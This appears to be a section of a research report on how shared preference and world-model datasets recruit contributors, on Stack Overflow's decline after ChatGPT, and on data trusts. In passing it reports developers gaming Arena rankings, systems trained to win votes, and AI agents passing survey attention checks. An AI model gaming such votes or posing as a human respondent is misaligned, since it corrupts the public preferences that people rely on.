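
The drug projects give some reason to expect that electricity companies would pool their records of turbine failures. Each company sees few serious failures, all of them would like better forecasts, and those that serve different regions compete little with one another. But they would probably keep the joint model to themselves, as the drug companies did. A company with valuable records can also license them to AI developers, so it could lose income by giving them away.

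A company is most likely to publish a model unprompted when it sells something that the model makes more useful, as Amazon does. This incentive may make good general-purpose models public, but publishing a model of a power station would not help an electricity company sell more electricity. In none of these cases did a company publish a detailed account of its own operations without payment, compulsion or something in return. The cases therefore give little support to the hope that essentially all industry researchers would contribute to a common model.

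A public funder could improve on this by paying for a pool on condition that its members publish the joint model. The EU did not impose that condition on MELLODDY, and some companies might not have joined if it had. Even a published model would only partly suit davidad's plan, in which people review the assumptions behind every prediction, because federated training produces a network whose assumptions nobody can easily read, from data that outsiders may not inspect.

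## Observation: how preference collections recruit contributors

One person's choice between two AI responses is worth almost nothing alone, so a member of the public can't hold out for something in return, as an electricity company can with its records. Organisers have tried offering people wages, free use of AI models, a part in an open project, or some influence over a company's rules. The resulting collections give some idea of what it takes to get people to answer, but they mostly record which chatbot response people liked, and a planner could learn little from them about how long a hospital may go without power.

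### Paying by the hour

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's Community Alignment dataset, one of the largest open collections. For the dataset, 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made 233,319 comparisons, picking the best of four responses each time. Meta hired them through a data-labelling platform at $28–90 an hour, depending on their country and education. They all went through training and attention tests. They explained 44% of their choices, and auditors read the explanations.

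If a comparison takes two minutes, those wages come to $0.93–3.00 per comparison, or about $220,000–700,000 for the whole dataset. The median contributor made 67 comparisons and would have earned $63–201 for a little over two hours' work. At the same rates, ten comparisons from each of a million people would cost $9m–30m. That is less than ARIA is spending on Safeguarded AI, so a government could afford the wages for a much larger collection.

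PRISM, an academic dataset, paid contributors less for more work. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money. The work took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour, which comes to about £10.50 per person and about £16,000 overall. Participants described their values, wrote instructions for an ideal AI, and then held 8,011 conversations in total with 21 models, scoring the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

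The researchers asked participants for two conversations about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something that divides their community. This brought in many conversations about abortion, religion and the Israel–Palestine conflict, whereas people who chose their own topics tended to ask about recipes and travel. A paying organiser can therefore get answers on subjects that people would not raise unprompted.

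The qualities that participants called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a response. How the conversations were set up may explain some of this. But the organiser of a shared preference model would still have to decide whether to record what people say they value in general, the particular choices they make, or both.

### Free use of AI models

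Chatbot Arena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, rewards people with access to AI models. A visitor types a prompt and receives responses from two unnamed models. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, the visitor then votes for one response, for a tie, or for "both are bad", and learns which models wrote the responses after voting. This stops a model's reputation from swaying the vote.

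Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, lets visitors put their questions to leading models for free. Voting takes them a few more seconds. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports over 240,000 votes after several months. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports more than 10 million by June 2026, over 40 times the number of comparisons in Community Alignment.

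But Arena's visitors choose themselves, and Kirk and colleagues describe them as a narrow community that mostly asks about coding and similar tasks. When they applied the same ranking method to both collections, OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse with PRISM's participants than with Arena's visitors, and some small open models did better. The difference could come from the people, the topics or the incentives. Chiang and colleagues found that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters, but this is more reassuring for coding questions than for contested ones such as abortion.

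The founders turned the project into a company in 2025. It sells AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with its visitors, and Constantin reports that annualised revenue reached $100m eight months after the service began. Investors valued the company at $3.1bn in October 2026, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The votes cost the company little more than the use of the models, and they now bring in enough money to sustain the collection, which is true of no other collection of this kind. LMArena, as the company was then called, promised that the site would always be neutral and open, but many of its customers are the developers whose models it ranks.

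*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that the rankings were already unfair because some developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and chance moved each measured score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be, on average, about 20 points above the true value. Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said that any developer could test models before release.

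Developers also receive data from the site, and the paper estimates that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the total. It finds that training on even limited extra Arena data could improve a model's results by up to 112% on a test built from Arena prompts. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such rankings measure how persuasive a response is to typical users rather than how well a model performs long and consequential tasks.

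A shared preference model would face the same pressure if its verdicts were worth money to AI developers. Even if every voter were honest, a developer could train its system to produce whatever wins votes.

### Volunteers

OpenAssistant set out in January 2023 to build an open alternative to ChatGPT without paying contributors. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers helped produce 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. The volunteers wrote prompts, replied as if they were the assistant, and ranked one another's replies.

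The volunteers earned points, which raised their level and their place on public leaderboards. Many of the points for a reply came only if other volunteers later ranked it highly, and volunteers lost points for spam. Moderators had a "Trollboard" of the people who had attracted the most complaints. The points system rewarded people for pleasing the majority, as do the crude schemes that peer prediction tries to improve on.

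Points did not spread the work evenly. Writing an opening prompt was so popular that the organisers had to hold a lottery to decide which prompts to continue. In the first published dataset, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations consisted of a single prompt, and only 10,968 were complete. A small number of people also did a large share of the work. Spanish was the second most common language, largely because well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning had publicised the project.

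Over 95% of the 270 OpenAssistant volunteers who answered a survey were glad to have taken part, although people who had lost interest were unlikely to see it. The project closed in October 2023. Its founder explained that running the infrastructure and moderation teams took more effort than the organisers could justify (Willison, 2023, *OpenAssistant is Completed*). One commenter on GitHub wrote that many contributors had already lost interest and left. Anyone can still use the final published set of 13,854 conversations, but nobody is adding to it.

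### Influence over a company's rules

People may also answer because they hope to change something. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for an AI system and vote on them. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result, and later added one of the principles, on respecting the rights of disabled people, to the rules it used to train Claude 3.

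In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank responses to sensitive prompts. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The respondents mostly agreed with the existing rules. Where they disagreed, OpenAI adopted some changes and postponed or rejected others. It also published the data.

The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Global Dialogues. In OpenAI's *Democratizing AI* (2025), a recording of a public event, the Project's director, Divya Siddarth, says that every eight weeks thousands of people from almost 70 countries discuss how AI affects them and what they want from it. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, said at the event that people consistently trusted chatbots more than the companies that make them, by about 30 percentage points. This gap in trust is another reason to have an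 independent body collect preferences.

The effects of Global Dialogues are harder to trace to a particular rule. The Project uses the data to evaluate AI models and to advise on policy. It also held a competition for other uses of the data, and the winner was a detective game that teaches young people about AI. In the Anthropic and OpenAI consultations, each company decided which answers to act on, so a participant had roughly a one-in-a-thousand share in advice the company could ignore. That may be enough to get an hour of someone's time, but people who learn that nothing changed have less reason to come back.

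| Collection | Size | Reward | Reach | Openness | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons, 3,603 people | $28–90 an hour | Five countries | Open data | One-off |
| PRISM | 8,011 conversations, 1,500 people | £9 an hour | English speakers born in 75 countries | Open data | One-off, in late 2023 |
| Chatbot Arena | Over 10 million votes | Free use of AI models | Anyone who visits the site | Public rankings, some data | Continuous, paid for by customers and investors |
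| OpenAssistant | 461,292 ratings, over 13,500 people | Points and recognition | 35 languages, mainly English and Spanish | Open data and code | Closed in 2023 |
| OpenAI's survey | Over 1,000 people | Possible influence on rules | Worldwide | Open data | Single survey in 2025 |
| Global Dialogues | Thousands of people per round | Possible influence on companies and policy | Almost 70 countries | Open data | A round every eight weeks |

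### Who is missing

Each reward attracts only some people. In OpenAssistant's survey, 89.1% of the volunteers were men, and the median age was 26. PRISM's organisers ran separate studies for 33 countries to stop the largest groups on Prolific from dominating, but their sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) could not use Prolific to test their work in Malaysia or Zimbabwe because it had too few participants there. People without internet access could not have joined any of these collections in the usual way.

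To test how much the choice of contributors matters, Kirk and colleagues drew groups of people from PRISM's American and British samples, let each group choose its favourite model, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. All-male groups tended to choose models that suited other people less well, and small groups chose worse than large ones. But even the best choice left many people dissatisfied. In the American sample, no model had more than a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when shown with three others.

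A collection can also leave out the responses that people would have preferred. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, while others would like a secular one. If an AI model writes four secular replies, a religious contributor has to choose one of them, and the dataset records a preference for secular comfort.

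To find out how common this is, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the five countries, showing them replies written to reflect different values, then gave the same prompts to 21 AI models. The models' English replies covered only 41% of the range of people's preferences. When a model wrote four replies independently, at least one reflected traditional values in only 15% of cases. Asking the model to write all four together and make them represent diverse values raised that to 60%.

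Meta used this method, which requires no additional recruiting, for Community Alignment. In tests with PRISM's prompts, it also made the data far more useful for training. Models trained on ordinary sets of replies to favour a particular set of values beat the original model only about half the time, while those trained on the varied sets beat it about 70–90% of the time.

### How long the answers last

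PRISM records what people thought in late 2023 of models instructed to answer in 50 words or fewer. A developer who trained a reward model on it today would be using judgements of responses quite unlike those people now see. People's standards may change as well. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that people have become harder to please, based on votes that different Arena visitors cast over many months on fixed versions of models.

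Views about which risks are acceptable probably change more slowly than tastes in chatbot replies. But a record of those views still has to be updated to cover new questions, such as whether people would let an AI agent manage their electricity supply.

A lasting preference model would therefore need regular rounds, ideally with some of the same people each time, so that the organiser could distinguish changes in opinion from changes in the sample. On the two-minute assumption, the wages for repeating Community Alignment every year would be less than 1% of Arena's annualised revenue. The greater difficulty is that a permanent panel also needs staff, translators and somebody to answer complaints, and a grant or research project usually pays for only one dataset.

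### Answers written by AI

Paid contributors can also use a chatbot to do the work. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero reported in 2025 that 34% of the Prolific participants they surveyed had used AI to help answer open-ended questions. AI-written answers were more alike than human ones. In another paper published that year, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of crowd workers used AI for a summarising task when nobody told them not to. Asking them not to use it and disabling copy and paste cut this by about half.

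Sean Westwood showed in 2025 that an AI agent could complete whole surveys for about five cents each and pass 99.8% of standard attention checks. On the two-minute assumption, a bot that made as many comparisons as the median contributor to Community Alignment would earn its operator at least $63. Meta's audits of written explanations might catch a crude bot, but a better one could write a plausible reason for every choice.

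These figures come from surveys and summarising tasks, so they do not measure the share of AI-written answers in any preference collection. PRISM's organisers discouraged participants from using AI. OpenAssistant did not pay its contributors, but its organisers thought some might have automated their entries, perhaps to climb the leaderboards.

AI-written answers would be especially harmful to a preference model. If chatbots lean towards one set of values and contributors let chatbots choose for them, the public will appear to agree with the chatbots. Checking that each contributor is a real person would keep out some bots, but it wouldn't stop people from pasting in a chatbot's answer, and contributors would have to give up some privacy.

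### Filtering ordinary users' votes

Developers can collect votes without paying anyone by occasionally showing users two responses to their own question, as ChatGPT does. Users know what they wanted, but they may click on either response just to get on with their work. *Users as Annotators*, the 2025 proposal to pair a stronger model with a weaker one, tries to detect this from each user's record. It assumes that a user picks the stronger model's response with probability

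½ + η(μ − ½),

where μ is the share of comparisons that the stronger model would win if everyone paid attention, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for a coin flipper to 1 for a careful judge. An algorithm estimates η for every user, and the developer then discards the votes of those below a threshold. It could also use η to give each user's votes more or less weight.

If μ is 0.7, a careful user will pick the stronger model 70% of the time and a coin flipper will pick it 50% of the time. If the developer keeps only users who pick the stronger model at least seven times in ten votes, the developer will discard 35% of the careful users and keep 17% of the coin flippers. With hundreds of votes per user, the two groups are easy to tell apart, but most people would contribute only a few.

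The method also has trouble with people who ask unusual questions. *Users as Annotators* notes that a fully attentive user whose questions the stronger model answers better 60% of the time leaves the same record as a mostly careless user whose questions it always answers better. The main analysis avoids this problem by assuming that μ is the same for everyone and known to the developer, for example from a few dozen comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts. But PRISM's rankings changed with the topic and with where people came from, so a filter that assumed a single μ could remove the people whose preferences are most needed to train a preference model.

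### Generating comparisons from an existing survey

PLURAL avoids recruiting contributors by reusing the Integrated Values Survey, for which interviewers questioned 156,658 people in 92 countries between 2017 and 2022. Agarwal and colleagues selected 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of age, sex and education, and kept only the questions about how people ought to live. An AI model then turned each person's answers into realistic prompts, each with one response the person should prefer and one they should not. For example, it might turn a respondent's view that children should be obedient into a parent's question about a defiant teenager.

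This produced about 500,000 comparisons, twice as many as Community Alignment, from people who had never been asked about AI. The comparisons kept much of the information in the original survey answers. A simple classifier identified which of five countries a respondent came from 89% of the time using the survey answers and 78% of the time using the generated comparisons, compared with 20% for guessing. Training on the comparisons also brought a model's answers closer to each country's values as measured in a separate study, reducing the error by up to 27.7% relative to strong alternatives.

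In a further test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the trained models' responses more typical of their country's values. The researchers asked them what was typical rather than what they themselves wanted, so PLURAL may capture a country's outlook better than the wishes of any person in it. Nobody in the survey saw or could correct the responses labeled in the dataset as ones they would prefer.

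An organiser could use such data to decide which questions to ask, or to fill gaps in countries where few people are available online. Treating a generated preference as someone's consent to a risk would be harder to justify. The approach also still depends on contributors, because updating the dataset requires tens of thousands of people to agree to another round of interviews.

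## Observation: contributions to public knowledge since chatbots

Paid contributors can use chatbots to answer survey questions for them, but chatbots can also give people less reason to contribute at all. Since 2008, programmers have answered one another's technical questions without pay on Stack Overflow, a public website. Their answers describe how software behaves, so the archive resembles part of a shared world model, written in prose. AI companies trained chatbots on this archive, and many programmers now ask a chatbot instead of asking on the site.

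### Stack Overflow after the release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) measured its effect by comparing Stack Overflow with four similar sites whose users were less likely to switch to ChatGPT. Two were programming sites, the Russian-language version of Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, though some people there reached it by disguising their location. The other two were for mathematics, which ChatGPT did badly at the time.

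The researchers counted the questions and answers posted each week from January 2022 to May 2023. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change on one site with the change on the others over the same period. If posts fell by 30% on Stack Overflow and 10% elsewhere, for example, Stack Overflow would have 0.7/0.9 = 78% of the posts expected from the other sites' experience, a relative fall of 22%. The researchers fitted the equation

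ln(posts) = site effect + week effect + β × T + error,

where T is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise. The site effect allows for some sites being larger, and the week effect for events such as holidays that affect them all. They estimated β at −0.163, which means that posts were 1 − e^−0.163 = 15% lower on average than they would otherwise have been. The standard error implies a range of roughly 5% to 24%. The gap widened as more people adopted ChatGPT, and had reached about 25% by the end of April 2023.

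This is probably an underestimate, because ChatGPT must have reduced posting on the comparison sites too. The method assumes that without ChatGPT all five sites would have followed similar trends, as they had before its release. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in six months. In the preceding years, they had fallen by about 7,000 a year.

ChatGPT did not just displace beginners' questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues grouped posts by how many times the author had posted before:

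| Author's earlier posts | Change relative to comparison sites |
|---|---|
| None | −8% |
| 1–10 | −22% |
| 11–100 | −22% |
| More than 100 | −15% |

The two most experienced groups cut back more on answers than on questions. The proportions of posts that other users voted up or down barely changed, so good posts seem to have declined along with bad ones. Posts about widely used programming languages such as Python and JavaScript fell the most, presumably because ChatGPT's training data contained more examples of them.

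*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found a similar overall fall of about 20% within 15 weeks. But it found a sharp drop in posts by new users, so it is unclear how much ChatGPT was already keeping newcomers away.

### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia by 2026

The number of new questions on Stack Overflow kept falling, from 109,120 in November 2022 to 17,915 in December 2024 and 969 in September 2026, according to figures that KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) takes from the site's public database. These counts leave out deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete old ones, so the true fall was probably even steeper.

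Nobody can repeat the original comparison for these later years, because good chatbots are now available in Russia and China and can do mathematics. AI was also not the only cause. The monthly number of questions had nearly halved from its 2014 peak by the time ChatGPT was released, and many users blamed moderators who were quick to close beginners' questions. Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* adds that a moderators' strike in 2023 and changes to the site's rules on AI content make the later figures hard to interpret. But that first decline took more than eight years, and the number then fell by 99% in less than four. The share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

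Wikipedia has declined much less. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports that human visits to Wikipedia fell 8% in a year, while total visits rose because of crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk. Neal Reeves and colleagues examined 12 language editions in 2024 and found no fall in edits or editors since ChatGPT's release, although readership had grown less where ChatGPT was available. But *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites 2025 research that found people reading and writing fewer articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute for Wikipedia.

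The two sites may differ because people use them for different reasons. A programmer posts a question to get a problem solved, and a chatbot solves it faster. A Wikipedia editor who wants other people to know about medieval bridges can't achieve that by using a chatbot. A shared world model would probably have both kinds of contributor, and would be more likely to lose the people who take part to solve their own problems.

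### Visitors, newcomers and recognition

People usually use a public resource before they contribute to it. A reader notices a mistake in an article and corrects it, or a programmer who came with a question stays to answer someone else's. If a chatbot gives people what they need, they never visit, and the resource loses potential contributors. Researchers called this the "paradox of re-use" before ChatGPT existed, because Google's search page was already showing facts from Wikipedia to people who would otherwise have visited the site.

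A smaller audience also gives existing contributors less recognition. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest this is one reason experienced users posted fewer answers. Awards such as Wikipedia's barnstars would presumably also lose some of their effect if fewer people saw them.

People can also keep working but stop sharing. *Coding Alone?* examines GitHub, where programmers publish code and comment on each other's. It finds that the link between developers' output and their participation in public discussion and review has weakened, even when it compares the same people over time.

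Resentment may also drive some contributors away. When Stack Overflow agreed in May 2024 to supply its content to OpenAI, some users deleted or defaced their answers in protest. The site restored the answers and suspended some users. In *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, Williams (2026) compares AI companies to the landowners who fenced off English common land. Williams notes that the companies hope for trillions of dollars in revenue, while the people whose work they trained on can expect low billions. Most of that is a $1.5bn settlement over pirated books, which pays nothing to people who gave their work away. Scientists who fear that an AI company will beat them to a result have a similar reason to hold back. But there is no good estimate of how much resentment has reduced contributions, and the convenience of chatbots alone could explain most of Stack Overflow's decline.

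### A model of knowledge collapse

Acemoglu and colleagues built a mathematical model of how far such a decline could go. In their model, people need two kinds of knowledge to make a good decision. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everyone. Specific knowledge, such as a particular patient's symptoms, concerns one case and is worthless without general knowledge.

In the simplest version, a decision succeeds only if the person is right about both general knowledge and the specifics of their own case. Suppose the chance of being right is 0.8 for general knowledge and 0.5 for specific knowledge, so the chance of success is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Effort that raises the chance of being right about the specifics to 0.6 adds 0.08 to the chance of success. If the chance of being right about general knowledge were only 0.4, the same effort would add 0.04. People therefore have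 more reason to study their own case when the community already knows a lot.

Their effort also adds a little to general knowledge, for example when a programmer fixes a rare bug and posts the solution. Each person's addition is too small to affect their own decisions, so they ignore it when choosing how hard to work. This is the same free-rider problem that the 1,000 laboratories face. The AI in the model supplies only specific knowledge. It lets people make good decisions with less effort, but they then add less to general knowledge.

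General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes. If X is the precision of general knowledge in one period, its precision in the next period, X′, is given by

1/X′ = 1/(X + E) + Σ²,

where E is what everyone's effort adds and Σ² measures how much the world changes between periods. Suppose X and E are both 1 and Σ² is 0.5. Then 1/X′ = ½ + ½ = 1, so knowledge stays at 1. If people start using AI and E falls to 0.5, X′ falls to 0.86. With E fixed at 0.5, knowledge would eventually settle at 0.78. But people with less general knowledge have less reason to make an effort, so E falls again and knowledge falls further.

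Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if people cut their effort sharply enough in response to AI, and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually falls to zero. With less accurate AI, the outcome can depend on how much the community knew at the start. More accurate AI always helps people in the short run, but beyond some point it makes them worse off in the long run. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, says this implies a temporary moratorium on agentic AI while public knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy.

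The model also gives a reason to build a shared world model. It predicts that when larger communities pool what their members learn, people are always better off and collapse is less likely, because everyone's effort adds to the same stock.

### What AI adds to the common stock

The most questionable assumption is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) cites AlphaFold, whose predicted protein structures are general knowledge that anyone can use. The Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI published is another example. In the numerical example, AI that added 0.5 in each period would fully make up for the lost effort. AI could also help people turn a private solution into a clear public explanation, so that the same effort would add more. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI generate some general knowledge in their model, knowledge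 can still collapse, but to a level above zero.

Kallel and El Louadi also note that nobody has measured how sharply people reduce their effort, although the result depends on it. Licensing and liability require doctors to keep learning, whatever a chatbot can tell them. Stack Overflow's decline doesn't prove that programmers are learning less, because they may be working through the same problems in private chats and company wikis. That is still a loss to the public. KIberblick points out that five people on one team may now each ask their own AI agent the same question.

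Stack Overflow's head of community argues, in a post quoted by Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), that people have changed how they get knowledge and that the knowledge itself has not disappeared. This is true of the existing archive. The drop in new posts would matter less if the missing questions were mostly repetitive, but evidence from the first six months suggests they were not, since highly rated posts fell along with the rest and duplicates made up only about 3% of the total. Votes are a poor measure of novelty, though. Many well-liked questions might have had an answer somewhere in the software's manual, and the public loses little when a chatbot finds it. The main loss is of questions about problems that no manual covers, especially with new software, and the monthly counts do not show how many of those there were.

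*When AI Improves Answers but Slows Knowledge Creation* (Sun, 2026) uses the share of questions that get answered to distinguish two problems. If people post fewer questions but the site still answers as large a share of them, people are mainly solving problems privately with AI, and the remedy is to encourage them to publish those solutions. If the share also falls, experts are leaving, and publishing AI solutions will not bring them back. On Stack Overflow, experienced users reduced their answers more than other users did, which suggests that the site was losing some experts within months.

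AI can help somewhat with a shared world model by adding knowledge, provided that AI companies publish what their systems discover. It helps much less with a shared preference model, because only people can say which risks they accept.

### Who is paid when AI companies pay

Traffic from crawlers has shown that free use of public knowledge costs its hosts money. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that crawlers accounted for 65% of its most expensive traffic. Its bandwidth for images, video and audio had grown by 50% since January 2024, according to *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025).

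Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy its articles, even for profit, so the Wikimedia Foundation cannot charge for the text. It instead sells fast, reliable access in a convenient format through Wikimedia Enterprise, whose customers include Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The money goes to the Foundation, which has servers and staff to pay for. None of it pays editors for their work. Khattar and Kostakis (2026), in *Mining the commons*, accept that heavy users should pay but worry that the Foundation could come to depend on a few AI companies. They propose limiting the share of the Foundation's budget that comes from any one customer, and reserving some of the income for smaller language editions and support for contributors.

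Other sites charge for crawling itself. In July 2025, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare began testing a system that lets a site set a price per page and refuse crawlers that don't pay it. Cloudflare collects the money for the site's owner. This works only if the site can tell which visitors are crawlers and what purpose they serve. Noroozian and colleagues note that some crawlers disguise themselves, and that blanket restrictions also shut out researchers and web archives.

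The largest sites negotiate their own deals. Reddit, a discussion site, earned $36m from licensing data in one quarter, compared with $549m from advertising, according to PPC Land. Reddit keeps the licensing income, although its users wrote the posts. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) argues that such deals should also benefit the people who produce the data. But splitting the $36m equally among Reddit's more than 100 million daily users would have given each of them less than 36 cents. Payments that small would persuade hardly anyone to write more, and could discourage some people, as small payments did in the experiments with Israeli students.

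Under a reciprocal licence, people who reuse a work give something other than money in return. The GNU General Public License, used for much free software, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to release it under the same licence. Contributors receive no payment, but they can use other people's improvements. Wikipedia and Stack Overflow use Creative Commons licences with a similar condition for adapted text. It is unsettled whether this condition covers an AI model trained on the text. Noroozian and colleagues point out that Creative Commons designed its licences to spread content, not to control what people use it for. In 2025 Creative Commons proposed CC Signals, which would let the holder of a collection ask AI developers for credit, financial or practical support, or openness in return. In most cases, developers would be free to ignore the request.

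A white paper summarised in NEMO's *Whitepaper highlights the public value in AI* proposes a compulsory levy on commercial AI systems trained on public content, with the proceeds going to creators, rights holders and cultural heritage institutions. Such a levy would not depend on goodwill, but it would leave open whom to pay for something like a Wikipedia article, which may have hundreds of authors and belongs to no one.

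## Data trusts, cooperatives and the EU register of data donation bodies

An individual contributor has little bargaining power against an AI company. An organisation acting for all contributors could negotiate terms, collect payments and refuse uses they object to. The two main designs are the data trust, in which an independent trustee makes the decisions, and the data cooperative, in which the contributors own the organisation and vote.

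### How a data trust works

*Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021), a report for the Global Partnership on AI, an international group of governments and experts, describes trusts that hold data and trusts that hold legal rights over data. For example, the residents of a town could record how long they could go without electricity and which risks they would accept for cheaper power, and place these answers in a trust. They could also place legal rights in it, such as the right to see what data a company holds about them, so that the trustee can use everyone's rights together.

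The trustee has a fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to act loyally and carefully in the members' interests. When a grid operator or an AI company asks to use the members' answers, the trustee checks whether the trust's founding terms allow the proposed use, and can then agree, negotiate conditions or refuse. Members do not have to study each request. They could sue the trustee if it sold their answers for its own gain, but lawsuits are expensive, so a member with little at stake may find the duty hard to enforce.

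Members leave by withdrawing their data or their permission to use it. Withdrawal stops future uses, but what an AI model has already learned from the data is hard to remove.

A data trust needs money for the trustee, lawyers and secure computers. The money could come from charities, governments, members or the companies that use the data. A trustee who depends on fees from those companies has a reason to approve their requests for data.

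### How a cooperative differs

*Data cooperative* (Fink, 2024) defines a data cooperative as an intermediary that manages data with its members or on their behalf, for their own benefit or to trade with outsiders. Members elect a board or vote on requests themselves, and they may share any profit. This makes them less dependent on one trustee's good faith but takes more of their time. If few members vote, a small group of enthusiasts will decide what happens to everyone's data.

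Many data cooperatives do not pool data. In *Data Cooperatives in Europe*, Bietti, Etxeberria and colleagues (2021) found that most cooperatives use technical tools that leave each person in charge of their own data. They argue that European data protection law encourages this by making a common pool of personal data costly for a small organisation to manage. A shared preference model has to combine people's answers, so separate personal data stores would be only a starting point.

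### What the two designs can and cannot fix

Both designs mainly help with participation, by making misuse less likely. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 5% chance that somebody will misuse their answers, that misuse would do £100 of harm, and that answering takes £2 worth of time. The expected cost of taking part is 0.05 × £100 + £2 = £7. If a trustee cuts the chance of misuse to 1%, the cost falls to £3. Residents who value helping the project at between £3 and £7 will now take part. Those who value it at less than £3 still won't, because the trust reduces their costs but gives them nothing for answering.

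People may be slightly more honest with a trustee, since they might tell it about an unpopular view that they would not publish. But residents who hope for a better deal still have a reason to exaggerate. A trustee could also act as the mediator in Sim and colleagues' payment rule, holding validation data that no contributor has seen, but it would owe loyalty to the people whose data it was checking.

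Neither a data trust nor a data cooperative addresses honest mistakes unless it also hires people to find them. Either can negotiate one payment for a large group, which solves the problem that one person's answers are worth almost nothing alone, but it still needs a rule for dividing the money. An equal split is simple, but it doesn't reflect how much each person's data improved the model.

### The Open Data Institute's pilots

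A review of the British AI industry had recommended data trusts as a way to give AI developers more data. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, then used government money to run three pilots from December 2018 to March 2019:

- with WILDLABS, a network for conservation technology, it looked at sharing video and sound recorded in the wild, to help reduce the illegal wildlife trade;
- with the charity WRAP, it looked at how companies could share data on food waste in their supply chains;
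- with the Royal Borough of Greenwich and the Greater London Authority, it looked at city data, including parking spaces, charging bays for electric cars and energy use.

The Open Data Institute chose subjects where organisations were anxious about pooling data, and it borrowed its methods from service design. The pilots were therefore closer to design exercises than to working trusts. In the food waste pilot, for example, the Open Data Institute spent three months studying how companies tracked waste, what encouraged or stopped them from sharing data, and which legal structures might suit them. For the London pilot, the public participation charity Involve asked some residents about their hopes and fears for a trust that would collect data from heat sensors in homes, as it describes in *Could "data trusts" increase trust in data?*

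According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the ODI reported "huge demand" from organisations around the world to explore data trusts. That interest did not show that anyone would put data into a trust or pay for one.

The pilots also started a legal argument. The ODI's lawyers advised that trust law was unsuitable, mainly because existing law does not treat data as property that a trust can hold. Ben McFarlane, a law professor at Oxford, replied that a trust could hold people's rights over their data instead. Trust law would supply the strict duty of loyalty. Without it, the founders have to create a similar duty through a contract or the rules of a company, which members may find harder to enforce.

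### What GPAI's survey found

Two and a half years after the pilots, the ODI and the Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation, surveyed the field for GPAI. They received 45 replies, 22 of them from people building or running data trusts or similar projects. Of these projects, 80% were less than five years old or not yet operating, and half had 1,000 members or fewer. Most relied on donations, public money or private investment. Only a quarter described any earned income, such as membership fees, data access charges or sales of analysis.

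Seven projects reported performing all six functions that GPAI expects of a data trust, but none qualified. Two had not started, two made technology for other people's trusts, one preferred not to call itself a trust, and one did not give its name. The last, Worker Info Exchange, helps gig workers obtain the data that companies hold about them. It was operating, but the researchers found no clear evidence that it had trustees with a duty to its members. Independent trustees, which distinguish a data trust from other arrangements, were the feature that projects most often lacked.

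The survey was small, and nearly three-quarters of respondents worked in Europe. Some expert respondents were losing patience, and a few said the idea had become "somewhat of a fantasy".

Powar, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *From policy to practice in data governance and responsible data stewardship*, still describe the use of data intermediaries as largely legal and organisational trials. Their 2022 survey included only two projects from strictly technical backgrounds, and both have since shut down. One, Device Analyzer, collected usage data from Android phones for researchers. Staff had to arrange each transfer by hand and negotiate contracts between institutions, which limited how much sensitive data it could share.

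### MIDATA and Driver's Seat

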